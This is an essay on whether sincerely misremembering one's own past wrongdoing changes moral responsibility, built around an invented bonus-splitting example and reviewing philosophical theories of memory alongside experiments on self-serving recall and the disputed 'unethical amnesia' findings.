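# Does misremembering past conduct affect moral responsibility?

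## What do misremembering and moral responsibility mean?

Misremembering an event means sincerely seeming to remember it in a way that differs from what happened. People misremember their own conduct too, and this matters to moral responsibility because most blame, perhaps all of it, comes after the act (Matheson 2024, *Blameworthiness Is Terminable*). Sometimes it comes so long after that the person who acted no longer has the facts right. Philosophers have written much less about people who remember wrongly than about duties to remember and blame for forgetting. Retkoceri (2020), in *Neurophilosophy and Ethics of False Memories and False Beliefs*, found that hardly anyone had studied the ethics of remembering in relation to false memory.

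In an invented example, Anna and a colleague each do half the work on a project, and their firm pays them a joint bonus of $1,000, which Anna has to divide. She keeps $700 and gives him $300, though nobody pressures her and she knows she has no special claim to the larger share. Five years later, Anna sincerely says that they split the money evenly, and she seems to remember sending him $500. The wrong is small, since her colleague received only $200 less than his share, so the example avoids the complications of brain injury, trauma and the horror of grave crimes.

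### Misremembering and its neighbours

If Anna instead remembered nothing about where the money went, though perhaps still recalling the project, she would have forgotten rather than misremembered. Forgetting is having no accessible memory of an event and no false one in its place. The definition requires only that the memory be inaccessible because, as Bernecker explains in *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, people often still have the information stored and would recover it with the right cue. They usually can't tell whether the information is gone or only inaccessible.

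Suppose instead that Anna remembers the $700 and says "we split it evenly" anyway. She is now lying, but with the same words she used when she sincerely misremembered. Her colleague, who hears only those words, has to guess whether she is lying or mistaken.

Or suppose Anna half knows. She avoids looking at an old bank statement in a drawer, and whenever the figure 700 comes to mind she thinks about something else, until she believes in the even split because she wants to. That is self-deception, and whether it gives people more reason to blame her is a separate question. People often describe self-deception as lying to oneself. *Do We Lie to Ourselves?*, a paper on autobiographical memory, discusses a need to lie about one's past in order to keep a positive self-image. The phrase fits this version of Anna but fits the original badly, because the original Anna isn't avoiding anything. Her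 wish to see herself as fair may still have shaped her memory, which would make hers a case of motivated misremembering, but that can happen without her ever having avoided the truth.

Confabulation is harder to distinguish from misremembering. Suppose Anna's colleague asks why she divided the money as she did. She has no idea, but says in all sincerity that it seemed only fair after his late nights. She is confabulating, which means sincerely giving a false or ungrounded account of what she did, or why. The philosopher Sarah Robins observes that researchers now use the word for the false statements of some clinical patients, for everyday false memories, and for the reasons people make up for their decisions and moral judgments. In the original case, when Anna tells her colleague about the even split, she is misremembering and also, strictly, confabulating, since her account is sincere and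 false. The two differ because a person can confabulate without seeming to remember anything, as Anna does when she invents her reason.

In *Misremembering* (2016), Robins uses the word more narrowly, only for errors that depend on the person having retained something of the event. She contrasts these with confabulation, where the representation is wholly inaccurate. Anna would probably still count as misremembering, since she has retained the project, the colleague and the $1,000, and gets only the division wrong. She would not count if there had never been a bonus. Theories of memory disagree about such boundaries, but the broad sense is more convenient for questions of blame, because her colleague has much the same complaint however the error came about.

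### No memory and false memory

Retkoceri argues that forgetting and misremembering differ morally, even though Anna lacks a true memory of the $700 either way. In Retkoceri's example, a traveller lost in a strange town asks an elderly man the way to the train station. The man says to go straight on and take the first left, and that the walk takes fifteen minutes. After thirty-five minutes, the traveller still hasn't found a station. The man may have known the way and given false directions because he enjoys playing pranks on strangers. He may have believed that he remembered the way and been mistaken. Or he may never have heard of a station nearby, known that he had no memory to go on, and guessed because he was too stubborn to admit it.

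The traveller is equally lost in both versions. But the man who misremembered seems to have made an honest mistake, which might clear him of blame, at least if he had no idea that he mixes things up easily. The man who guessed was deceptive in pretending to remember, and reckless in making a claim he had no grounds for. The two men differ in what they believe about their own minds. On Retkoceri's analysis, a person with no memory either has never considered the question or believes that she does not remember, whereas a person with a false memory believes, at least tacitly, that she is remembering.

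The same reasoning applies to Anna. If she drew a blank and still said "we split it evenly", she would be guessing in her own favour and passing the guess off as memory. She could instead say that she doesn't know, and once she notices the gap she has a reason to look up the payment. The Anna who misremembers notices no gap and sees nothing to look up, so she has the better excuse. Her colleague, though, may be worse off with her than with an Anna who has forgotten and admits it. "I don't know" wouldn't contradict his version of events, but a sincere "it was even" does, and if other people believe her, he will look confused or grasping. The directions case doesn't show this, because the old man had not wronged the traveller before he spoke.

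### Responsibility, blameworthiness, desert and answerability

"Responsible" has several meanings. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, distinguishes them using the example of a guest who knocks over an expensive vase at a party. The guest is causally responsible because his movements explain why the vase broke. He is legally responsible if a court could make him pay, and morally responsible if it would be appropriate for the host to resent or rebuke him. There is also role responsibility, a duty that comes with a position, such as Anna's responsibility to divide the money.

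Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and an act that makes it appropriate to hold her to account for it. Holding her to account is a further step, so Anna can be responsible for the split even if her colleague never finds out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes holding someone to account as responding to her in ways made appropriate by the judgment that she is responsible.

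A person is blameworthy for an act if she is a fitting target of blame for it. Matheson explains "fitting" with the example of a bear. If a bear with sharp claws is coming towards you, fear is fitting because it accurately represents the bear as fearsome, even if feeling it is a bad idea because it will alert the bear. Similarly, the colleague's anger is fitting if Anna wronged him as he thinks she did, even if he has excellent reasons to suppress it, such as the fact that she is now his boss. By blame, Matheson means holding an act against someone, which takes more than judging the act to be bad. It involves being angry or disappointed with her, insisting that she make amends, or changing the relationship.

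Desert is what a person merits because of what she did, apart from any good that giving it would do. Philosophers disagree about the last part of that definition. Moritz Schlick, writing in 1930, thought that punishment should aim only to influence motives for future conduct. On his view, the firm has no reason to reprimand Anna unless the reprimand would change how somebody behaves. But if she deserves a reprimand, she deserves it even if it would change nothing. Desert can also differ from fittingness. Matheson notes that Carlsson thinks blame stays fitting forever, although the wrongdoer can stop deserving it.

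Answerability is being open to the demand to explain and justify one's act. Philosophers also use the word in other ways, but a similar sense appears in Tognazzini's survey, as the view that a responsible person ought to account for her behaviour by explaining her intentions and beliefs in acting. Anna's colleague can fairly ask why she kept $700, but she can't tell him, because her false memory leaves her believing she never did. She is still open to the demand, even though she can no longer meet it.

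### The control and awareness conditions

On the standard account, blameworthiness has two necessary conditions, and Bernecker gives a rough version of each. Under the control condition, people are responsible only for what they had suitable control over, so Anna is responsible for keeping the $700 only if it was in her power to keep it or not. Under the awareness condition, people are responsible only if they were suitably aware of what they were doing and of its moral character. Anna has to know that she is taking more than her share, not just that she is typing "700" into a box, and in Bernecker's version she must also believe, as she does it, that it is wrong.

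The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person might need to be aware of: the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. Anna was aware of all four. She knew that she was giving herself $700 of the money she and her colleague had earned equally. She knew that this was unfair, or at least knew the facts that made it unfair (philosophers dispute which of these is required). She also knew that her colleague would end up $200 short, and that she could have typed 500 instead.

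The verdict may change if one of these is missing. If Anna had misread the payment form and thought the $700 was going to him, her ignorance would look like an excuse. It would look much less like one if she had misread the form because she knowingly skipped the instructions when she couldn't be bothered to read them. Philosophers call this "tracing", which means basing blame for a later failure on an earlier choice that the person made with control and awareness.

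Attributionists reject the two conditions. They hold that people are responsible for whatever expresses their attitudes, with or without control and awareness. This dispute doesn't affect whether Anna is responsible for the split, because she meets both conditions and keeping the money also expressed her attitude to her colleague. It could affect whether she is responsible for the false memory, since she neither chose that memory nor knows that it is false.

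Khoury and Matheson, in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, call both conditions synchronic, meaning that a person has to satisfy them when she acts. What Anna remembers five years later therefore seems irrelevant. Even if she had forgotten everything on the way home, she would have been just as free and aware on the afternoon when she typed in the figures.

That reasoning is sound, but it shows only that Anna was blameworthy then. Matheson distinguishes what makes a person blameworthy when she acts from what makes her blameworthy afterwards, and the two conditions settle only the first. Clarke's *Still Guilty* defends the view that once you are blameworthy for something, you always are; Matheson denies it. People also sometimes treat later memory as relevant. Bernecker compares two people accused of the same kind of wrong. One has lost all memory of it through no fault of his own, while the other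 took a forgetting pill before he did it. Bernecker writes that the innocent memory loss may mitigate moral as well as criminal responsibility, but the deliberate loss does not. If only the moment of the act mattered, it is hard to see how innocent memory loss could mitigate anything, unless it affects how others should treat the man now and not how blameworthy he is for what he did.

### Four questions about Anna

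"Is Anna responsible?" is therefore too blunt. It runs together four questions:

1. Is she still to blame for the split?
2. Is she to blame for the false memory?
3. Is she to blame for what she does because of it?
4. Which responses to her are fitting now?

The split is in the past, and whether Anna is still to blame for it depends on the conditions above and on whether and how blameworthiness changes over time. The false memory came later, and people do blame each other for such errors. Trakas, in *Mnemonic agency?*, gives the example of someone who remembers telling their partner to pick up their child from school but never did. Nobody makes such a mistake intentionally, yet the partner will say "you should have told me", as if the person could have done otherwise. Whether that is fair depends partly on how much control people have over what they remember.

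A separate question is whether Anna is responsible for what she does later. Suppose her colleague complains about the old bonus, a manager asks Anna about it, and he drops the complaint because Anna says they split it equally. Bernecker similarly distinguishes judging people for past wrongs they have forgotten from judging them for harm they cause by forgetting. Misleading the manager is a new act, so it has to be tested separately for control and awareness. Anna controls what she says but doesn't know it is false, which seems to excuse her unless she is to blame for the false memory. Her responsibility for a later act can therefore depend on her responsibility for the false memory, but it doesn't always. If she also humiliates her colleague in front of the office, she may be at fault for that whether or not her memory is accurate.

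Blame is fitting only if it is accurate, so it matters what exactly the colleague holds against her. He may fittingly be angry at her for short-changing him, but not for lying, because she isn't lying. He can also ask for some things without blaming her. If a clerical error had sent her his $200, for example, she would still have to hand it over.

The four questions can have different answers without contradiction. One person could think that Anna is as much to blame for the split as she ever was, but blameless for the false memory and for what she told the manager. Another could think that years of decent dealing have reduced her blame for the split, but that she is at fault for misleading the manager, because she had good reason to doubt her memory and the payment record was in her inbox. It would be a mistake to conclude that she has nothing to answer for because she isn't lying, or that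 she must be lying now because she cheated over the split.

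## How does memory reconstruct the past?

When people recall the past, they build a memory from the traces they stored at the time and from what they know and believe now, a process psychologists call reconstruction. Anna may therefore have come to remember an even split without ever trying to fool herself.

Philosophers long thought of memory as a kind of copying. Plato compared it to wax that takes the impression of a seal, and Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, calls this family of views the xerox model. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett did a lot to discredit it in *Remembering* (1932). He asked English readers to retell a Native American story, some of them repeatedly over months. Their versions got shorter and more English. Canoes became boats, and readers dropped or explained the parts that puzzled them. Bartlett proposed that people remember with the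 help of a schema, an organised body of general knowledge about how things usually go, and use it to fill in what they have forgotten.

### From the bonus to the memory of it

Anna's memory begins with encoding, on the afternoon she typed in the figures. She could encode only what she noticed, and how she understood her feelings may also have affected the memory. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* presents a theory that predicts that the emotion concepts people apply during an event will alter how they remember it. If that is right, Anna would store a slightly different memory of the afternoon if she took her unease for guilt than if she took it for tiredness.

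*The Construction of Autobiographical Memories in the Self-Memory System* (Conway and Pleydell-Pearce, 2000) proposes a model in which people draw on a large body of knowledge about their own lives rather than a single recording. Crane, Goddard and Pring (2009) describe the levels of this knowledge, which run from lifetime periods ("when I was at college") through general events (attending lectures) to specific ones (a first lecture). Anna would have stored something about her years at the firm, how bonuses worked there, and perhaps the sight of "700" on the screen. Five years later, she may have forgotten the 700 but kept the rest, which still lets her work out what probably happened.

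Anna then encounters a cue, such as her colleague mentioning the old bonus. Conway and Pleydell-Pearce call the combination of a person's active goals and her picture of herself the "working self", and hold that it controls access to the stored knowledge. Anna will search with different cues if she wants to settle a complaint than if she is writing an apology. According to the encyclopedia entry *Autobiographical Memory*, the working self also evaluates what the search retrieves. If Anna thinks of herself as fair, she may therefore accept a scene with $500 in it but search again after one with $700. *The Self and Autobiographical Memory* (Conway, Singer and Tagini, 2004) describes the resulting tension as one between correspondence, or matching what happened, and coherence, or fitting what the person believes about herself.

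Once Anna has recalled the bonus, the recollection becomes something she can remember in its turn. Bensusan (2025), in *When remembering gets it wrong*, writes this as a function:

y = f(x₁, …, xₙ, a₁, …, aₙ)

Here y is what Anna retrieves, each x is something she has retained, and each a is something that has come along since, such as a quarrel with her colleague. She retains y as well, so the next retrieval is y′ = f(y, x₁, …, xₙ, a₁, …, aₙ). By the sixth telling, she may mostly be remembering the fifth. Bensusan offers this as a philosophical picture of memory, not an experimental result, but it fits what Fivush and Grysman (2023) report in their review, that people use conversation and reminiscing to make their memories more coherent and meaningful.

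Present beliefs can distort what people remember, and Schacter (2021), in *The seven sins of memory*, calls this "bias". One common form is consistency bias, where people rewrite the past to agree with what they think or feel now. In 1973, the political scientist Gregory Markus asked people for their views on issues such as legalising marijuana. In 1982, he asked for their views again, and asked what they had said in 1973. Their recollections were closer to their 1982 views than to their original answers. *Bias and constructive processes in a self-memory system* (2024) connects such errors to Conway's working self, and also discusses self-enhancing and positivity biases.

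### Grades, past selves and John Dean

People's memories of themselves are usually hard to check, but remembered grades can be compared with school records. Bahrick, Hall and Berger (1996), in *Accuracy and Distortion in Memory for High School Grades*, had 99 college students recall their high school grades and checked 3,220 of the recalled grades. The students correctly recalled 89% of their As but only 29% of their Ds, and most of the wrong answers were higher than the actual grade.

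Bahrick, Hall and Berger found no correlation between how lopsided a student's errors were and how many grades the student remembered correctly. If the students had pushed the bad grades out of their minds, those with the most lopsided errors should have remembered the fewest grades correctly. Bahrick, Hall and Berger concluded that the students first forgot the grade for some other reason and then filled the gap with something more pleasant. Bahrick, Hall and Da Costa (2008), in *Fifty Years of Memory of College Grades*, reached a similar view, and wrote that their data conflict with theories in which a substitute memory actively blocks an unpleasant one. If Anna's case is similar, she first forgot the $700 and then came to remember an even split. A D in chemistry wrongs nobody, though, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to cases like hers.

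*From chump to champ* (Wilson and Ross, 2001) reports six studies of how people rate their past selves. Participants criticised their distant past selves more than their present selves, and in one study they did so even though their ratings from the time showed no improvement. They also thought they had improved more than their acquaintances and siblings had over the same period. Wilson and Ross theorise that people maintain a good opinion of themselves by criticising their past selves.

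Anna could therefore remember the split as greedy and still think well of herself now, by concluding that she has improved a lot since. So her wish to think well of herself isn't enough to predict which way her memory will err.

The third study concerns memory for conversations. John Dean was counsel to President Nixon and helped cover up the White House's part in the Watergate burglary of 1972. In June 1973, he described dozens of meetings to a Senate committee in such detail that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". It later emerged that Nixon had been secretly taping the Oval Office. In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two conversations, the only ones that Dean had described and for which Neisser had an apparently unedited transcript.

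Dean testified that when he came in on 15 September 1972, Nixon asked him to sit down and told him that he had done a good job. Dean also said he had warned Nixon that the matter might start to unravel some day. In the transcript, Nixon says none of this at the start of the meeting, and Dean gives no such warning and instead predicts that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Neisser doubts that Dean was lying, since the real conversation was just as incriminating as the one he described. He thinks Dean was describing the meeting as it should have gone, with himself at the centre.

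Dean remembered the meeting of 21 March 1973 much better, at least for the first hour, when he gave Nixon a report he had prepared in advance. He forgot almost everything that happened after Robert Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, joined them. He remembered Nixon saying that a million dollars for the burglars would be no problem. Nixon had said this several times that day, but Dean placed it in a meeting eight days earlier.

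Yet Dean was right that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it. Neisser coined the word "repisodic" for memories like Dean's, which seem to be of one event but draw on a series of them. This is only one case, and Neisser guesses that Dean reconstructed more than most people would, because he was ambitious and the stakes were enormous.

### A wish or a guess

A flattering error can come from motive or from inference. Anna may remember an even split because she wishes she had made one. Or she may have forgotten the figure and inferred 500 because she normally splits things evenly. In that case she would be making a reasonable guess without noticing that it is a guess.

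All three studies are compatible with both explanations. A student with mostly Bs who forgets a D would do best to guess B, and she would flatter herself without wanting to. Almost any error about a D would also raise the grade. People usually offer a visitor a chair, so Dean could have assumed that Nixon did (or, as Neisser suggests, Nixon may have waved him to one). By June, Dean also knew that the cover-up had unravelled, so hindsight alone might have led him to remember giving the warning. He did not remember the compliment that Nixon really paid him later in the meeting, for "putting your fingers in the leaks", although we would expect him to if vanity were the whole explanation.

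Researchers still disagree about why people see their past selves as worse than their present ones. Stanley and De Brigard (2019), in *Moral Memories and the Belief in the Good Self*, favour a motivational explanation. They cite an earlier experiment in which Wilson and Ross told some participants to evaluate themselves favourably and others to be accurate, and the first group more often described inferior past selves. This shows that people use the past to look good when asked to, but they could have been choosing what to mention without misremembering anything. *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals* (2024) reports six experiments with 1,796 participants and no evidence of motivated self-perception across time. Its alternative explanation is that good traits tend to strengthen over the years relative to bad ones, so the traits that distinguish a past self from the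 present one will mostly be bad.

People can fill gaps in memory even when their self-image isn't at stake. In a 1980 experiment by the psychologist Rand Spiro, participants read about Bob, who didn't want children, and his girlfriend Margie. In one version, Margie was horrified because she badly wanted them. Some participants who read that version then learned that the couple had married anyway, and later "remembered" events that would explain it, such as an agreement to adopt.

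Choice blindness experiments are closer to Anna's case because they concern people's own choices. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they defended a choice they had not made. One man praised a woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none. They were confabulating, much as Anna does when she makes up a reason for the split.

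Claiming to have chosen the switched face didn't make participants look kinder or fairer, so a wish to seem good can't explain their answers, though a wish to seem to have reasons might. Unlike Anna, the participants were also holding misleading evidence, so the experiments show how readily people explain a choice they supposedly made, but not how often they misremember one unprompted.

What would tell motive and inference apart? The best cases are those in which the two predict different errors:

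- Suppose Anna had once been unusually generous and kept only $300. If she fills gaps from habit, she should drift towards remembering 500 and so do herself an injustice. If she is protecting her image, she has no reason to lose the 300.
- Suppose a habitually greedy person once split a bonus evenly. Inference predicts that he will remember taking more than he did, provided he knows what he is like.
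- Suppose a bystander with nothing at stake knows Anna's habits as well as she does, saw the figures, and has forgotten just as much. If he also comes to remember an even split, there is no need to bring in her wishes.

Experimenters can also vary the motive directly, by threatening some participants' self-image or paying for accuracy, while keeping what participants know the same. If the errors then change, knowledge of past habits can't be the whole explanation.

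Even good evidence of this kind may not give a clear answer about one person. Anna's belief that she normally splits things evenly could itself be wishful, and a sensible inference from it would then distort her memory in the same way. Or she might make an honest guess and not check it because she likes it, whereas she would have looked for the bank statement if she had guessed 700.

### Two theories of what counts as an error

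Philosophers disagree about whether a reconstruction like Anna's counts as remembering. On the causal theory, a person remembers an event only if her present memory derives in the right way from her past experience of it. Bernecker explains this partly as counterfactual dependence: if she had represented the event differently then, she would seem to remember it differently now. He also requires the memory to be both true and faithful to how she originally saw the event.

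That leaves some room for change. A person who saw a blue jay in a mulberry tree and now recalls only a bird in a tree is still remembering, because what she recalls follows from what she saw. By the same rule, Anna would be remembering if she recalled only that she took more than half. Her apparent memory of an even split doesn't count as remembering because it is false. For Bernecker, though, a memory is confabulated when it lacks the causal link to experience, so a confabulation can be true by luck. If Anna would seem to remember 500 whatever figure she had typed, then the 500 is confabulated, and would be even if she had split the money evenly. The rest of what she remembers may still depend on her experience, so her memory as a whole looks more like misremembering.

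The simulation theory drops the causal requirement. In *Mental Time Travel* (2016), Kourken Michaelian argues that to remember is to imagine an event from one's own past using a reliable system for building such scenes. The system usually draws on traces of the event, but it need not. On this view, a person misremembers when a reliable system produces a false scene, but confabulates when the system is unreliable, even if the scene it produces happens to be true.

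Simulation theorists and Bernecker can therefore disagree about Anna. If a generally reliable system produced the 500 purely from her habits, a simulation theorist would call it misremembering, while Bernecker would call that detail a confabulation. And if she had in fact split the money evenly, a simulation theorist would say she was remembering the split, but Bernecker would not. Neither theory determines whether a wish influenced her memory.

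The philosopher Felipe De Brigard argues that misremembering needn't mean that memory has malfunctioned. As Bensusan describes his view, memory belongs to a larger system for thinking about what might have happened and what might happen next. Storing the gist and filling the gaps with plausible details takes fewer resources than storing everything, and is more useful in a changing world. Bensusan objects that this still treats human memory as second best to a perfect recorder. He thinks no memory could work as a perfect recorder, since even a video is useful only to someone who interprets it in the light of what has happened since.

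### Why most memories can still be true

None of this implies that most memories are false. Bernecker quotes the psychologists Bernstein and Loftus as writing that "all human memory is false to some degree", but a memory with one wrong detail can be right about everything else. Dean's memory, for example, was right about the cover-up. In experiments better known for implanting false memories, Ira Hyman and colleagues also asked students about real childhood events that their parents had reported, and the students generally remembered 80 to 90% of them. Researchers who study memory errors also choose conditions that produce them, so the error rates they find are a poor guide to ordinary recall.

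Filling gaps in memory can make people more accurate. Bahrick, Hall and Berger think this partly explains why students recalled their As so well, since a student who got almost all As can forget a particular grade, guess A and be right. But this method fails on the exceptions. If Anna split nineteen of twenty bonuses evenly and has forgotten every figure, assuming an even split will make her right about those nineteen and wrong about the one her colleague is complaining about.

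## Do people misremember their own wrongdoing in their favour?

Some people misremember their own wrongdoing in their favour, but the best experiments found only a small to medium bias, mainly among people who had broken their own standard of fairness. Most participants showed no such bias. Other researchers have failed to replicate a broader and better-known claim, that people develop "amnesia" for their unethical acts.

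Studies of this question measure different things. Suppose Anna can barely picture the afternoon of the split but knows she kept $700. Her memory is dim, but it could still be accurate. Or suppose she remembers the afternoon vividly but thinks it was in March when it was in May. That error doesn't make her look better. Even an error about the money might not favour her, since she could remember keeping $800. To show that people remember their conduct as better than it was, researchers have to know what each person did and then check whether the errors favour that person, which few studies do.

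### Five experiments on dividing money

Ryan Carlson, Molly Crockett and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 3,190 people to test whether people misremember their own conduct in their favour. Participants played a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money and the other has to accept the result. Each participant made five decisions, each with a different anonymous stranger.

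The first two experiments took place in a laboratory in Zurich. Participants made five decisions about what percentage of a sum to give away, knowing that the researchers would carry out one of them. The sum was between 10 and 30 Swiss francs, but participants didn't know the exact amount. They then did a numeracy test for about five minutes, which was long enough to push the decisions out of short-term memory. Afterwards, the researchers unexpectedly asked them what percentage they had given on average, and offered another 5 francs to anyone who came within 10 percentage points. The other three experiments ran online with sums of 10 to 30 cents, and every percentage point of error cost participants 2% of their bonus.

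In Experiment 1, the 109 participants analysed recalled giving more than they had, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (d = 0.23). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The bias was significant in the stingier half of the participants (d = 0.34) but not in the more generous half (d = 0.13). However, the difference between the halves was not itself significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that stingy people misremember more.

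Carlson and colleagues suspected that they had used the wrong threshold. A person who gives away 20% may sincerely think that is plenty, and so have no reason to misremember it. From Experiment 2 onwards, before any money changed hands, they asked participants what the smallest acceptable gift was, so that they could compare people who gave less than their own standard with people who met or exceeded it.

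| Experiment | People who broke their own standard | Bias in their favour (d) | People who met or exceeded it | Bias in their favour (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (laboratory) | 69 | 0.54 | 165 | 0.02 |
| 3 (online) | 143 | 0.30 | 461 | 0.04 |
| 4a (online) | 231 | 0.40 | 478 | 0.02 |

The bias was significant in all three groups of people who broke their own standard of fairness, and in none of the other groups. Even the stingier half of those who kept to their standard showed no significant bias, though there was a hint of one in Experiment 3 (d = 0.14). Anna would count as breaking her own standard because she knew she had no claim to more than half, but someone who kept $700 in the honest belief that 70% was fair would not.

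Roughly two thirds to three quarters of the participants in these experiments kept to their standard. Crockett stressed in Neuroscience News' *Memory misfires help selfish maintain their self-image* that the majority behaved generously and remembered it accurately. Many of those who broke their standard also remembered accurately. In Experiment 3, 79 of the 143 made no error.

### Testing whether a wish explains the error

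These results alone don't rule out innocent guessing. People who gave less than they thought was fair could have forgotten the amount and based their guess on what they thought was fair.

Carlson and colleagues tested whether participants guess from their standard by looking at people who gave more than they thought they had to. If participants guess this way, these people should remember giving less than they did. Instead, their average bias was close to zero in both Experiment 2 (69 people, d below 0.001) and Experiment 3 (207 people, d = 0.04). When they made errors, they erred away from their standard about as often as towards it. Among people who gave less than their standard, most of those who made errors erred towards it (the 95% confidence interval for this share was 59% to 83% in Experiment 2 and 54% to 78% in Experiment 3).

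This is good evidence against guessing from one's standard, but people could instead be guessing from what they normally give. The researchers had asked for the least a person could acceptably give, which may be less than she normally gives. If most people are fairly generous in daily life and guess from habit, those who were generous in the experiment would guess about right, while those who were unusually stingy would guess too high. This would explain the pattern in the data without assuming that people wish to look good.

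Experiments 4a and 4b tested the motive more directly. In 4a, 709 people divided money freely, as before. In 4b, the researchers gave each of 579 new participants the five decisions of someone from 4a and made them move a slider to those amounts. The researchers told them that chance had set the amounts and that they were not responsible for them. If people misremember to protect their self-image, these participants should have had little reason to misremember.

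In Experiment 4a, other people copied the decisions of 181 standard-breakers, so both members of each pair had to remember the same figures. The standard-breakers showed a clear upward bias in memory (d = 0.42), while the copiers showed no significant bias (d = 0.11). This addresses the worry that stingy decisions in the earlier experiments might simply be easier to misremember upwards. Someone who gave nothing, for instance, can only err by remembering that she gave something. But the copiers had just as much room to err upwards as the people whose decisions they copied.

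The second result is less clear. In 4b, 217 participants had to give less than they considered fair. They did misremember in their own favour (d = 0.28), though less than people who had chosen freely. Carlson and colleagues then divided them by how responsible they said they felt. The 138 who felt "not at all responsible" showed no bias (d = 0.05). The 79 who felt at least somewhat responsible, despite the instructions, showed about as much bias as any group in the series (d = 0.50).

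Carlson and colleagues take this as strong evidence of motive. It is the best evidence available, but the researchers did not randomly assign participants to feel responsible, so the 79 may have differed from the 138 in other ways, as they acknowledge. They also asked about responsibility after the memory test, so what people remembered could have affected how responsible they felt.

The other gap is that participants may have been guessing from habit. A person who knows that chance fixed the amounts has no reason to guess them from her own habits, so she should show no bias whether the usual cause is motive or guessing. Results from the participants who felt responsible could distinguish the two explanations, but only if those participants understood that the choice had not been theirs. If some felt responsible because they had misread the instructions, they could have been guessing from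 habit. Motive still seems to me the more likely explanation of the series as a whole, but guessing could account for part of the effect.

Participants might also have remembered how much they had given and lied about it. Carlson and colleagues think this unlikely, because the game was anonymous, participants knew that the researchers could check their answers, and scores on a questionnaire about the desire to look good predicted little about their errors. In the Zurich experiments, though, participants could exaggerate by up to 10 percentage points without penalty. The online experiments did not allow this, and the bias remained.

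A bigger difficulty in applying these results to Anna is that she is sure of her memory. In the online experiments, the people with the largest errors tended to be the least confident, and those who had broken their own standards were less confident than everyone else. Participants also had to estimate an average over five decisions, which requires some arithmetic as well as memory. The experiments may therefore have recorded flattering guesses more often than a definite false memory of sending $500.

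### Memory as an excuse

The economists Saucet and Villeval (2019) ran a similar experiment in *Motivated Memory in Dictator Games*. Participants chose between two ways of dividing money and later recalled what the other person got. They remembered their altruistic choices better than their selfish ones. The gap disappeared when a computer made the choice at random, which fits the finding that responsibility matters. Paying participants for accuracy improved their recall only of the altruistic choices. But the gap is in accuracy, and someone who forgets a selfish choice doesn't necessarily remember making a kinder one.

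Galeotti, Saucet and Villeval (2020), in *Unethical amnesia responds more to instrumental than to hedonic motives*, tested people's memory of cheating after three weeks. Their 1,322 online participants played 20 rounds of a game with a wheel of six empty squares. In the main version, each player picked a square in her head, saw the numbers 1 to 6 appear in the squares, and reported the number in hers. Higher numbers paid more. Nobody could detect a lie in a single round, but a player who reported mostly fives and sixes had very probably cheated. About 27% of players in this version were classified as dishonest by a statistical test.

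Three weeks later, the researchers paid participants to recall accurately how often they had reported each number. Before the recall test, some learned that they could give up part of their earnings at the end, and should do so if they had inflated their numbers. Others learned that they would not have this option. A control group had played a version in which they clicked on their square openly, so they couldn't cheat, but they saw a similar spread of numbers.

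Among dishonest participants who hadn't reported a six every time, those who could give money back remembered their average report as 0.54 lower than it was, and those who couldn't give any back remembered it as 0.29 lower. Control participants had done nothing wrong, but those who had seen similarly high numbers also remembered their average as 0.29 lower than it was.

In the control group, even innocent people remembered the high numbers as lower than they were, because a lopsided set of numbers is harder to remember than an even one. Without that group, the cheats' error of 0.29 would have looked like self-flattery. Galeotti and colleagues conclude that needing an excuse to keep the money distorted people's memories, but that wanting to feel good about themselves was not enough to do so.

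One objection is that participants who could give money back also had a reason to lie, because claiming to have reported modest numbers would justify keeping their earnings. Paying for accuracy discourages that lie but doesn't rule it out. A follow-up with 1,005 participants tested memory on the same day and found weaker results. The errors were 0.26 for dishonest participants who could give money back, 0.18 for those who couldn't and 0.07 for the control group. Only the difference between the first group and the control group was significant.

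Galeotti and colleagues therefore disagree with Carlson and colleagues about whether wanting to protect one's self-image is enough to cause misremembering. Participants in the dictator games had no further decision to justify, yet those who had broken their own standards still misremembered. The wheel game may have missed a similar effect. People in its control group hadn't chosen their numbers, so they may have paid less attention to them and remembered them less well, which would have made the cheats' memories look better by comparison. If Galeotti and colleagues are right, Anna is more likely to misremember the split when her colleague asks for his $200 than when she is reminiscing about the project.

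### The claim of "unethical amnesia"

In 2016, Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino reported nine studies with 2,109 participants and concluded that memories of unethical acts become less clear and vivid over time than other memories. They called this "unethical amnesia". According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Unethical Actions Fade Faster*, they thought that these memories fade because people want to reduce their distress and keep a positive self-image, and that the fading makes people more likely to act unethically again.

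Matthew Stanley, Brenda Yang and Felipe De Brigard (2018) pointed out that amnesia means losing memories, whereas eight of the nine studies measured only what remembering felt like. The other, Study 5, tested accuracy. In it, 88 people read a story about a chemistry exam and imagined being the main character, who either cheated or didn't. A week later they judged 18 statements about the story as true or false. Those who had imagined being honest got 15.23 right on average, against 14.37 for those who had imagined cheating. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

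Stanley, Yang and De Brigard ran the study again with 228 people and found no significant difference. Participants who imagined cheating did slightly better this time, averaging 13.15 correct answers against 12.52. In a second attempt with 232 people, the scores were almost identical, and they stayed close among participants who found the story easy to imagine and thought cheating seriously wrong. The researchers also found no effect in a third study, which had 228 people and a new story about a driver who hits a parked car and leaves without a note.

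Even if Study 5 had replicated, we could infer little about Anna from it. The participants hadn't cheated anybody, and the 18 statements concerned details that appeared in both versions of the story. A low score would show that people who imagine cheating forget some of the surrounding details, not that they come to believe they were honest.

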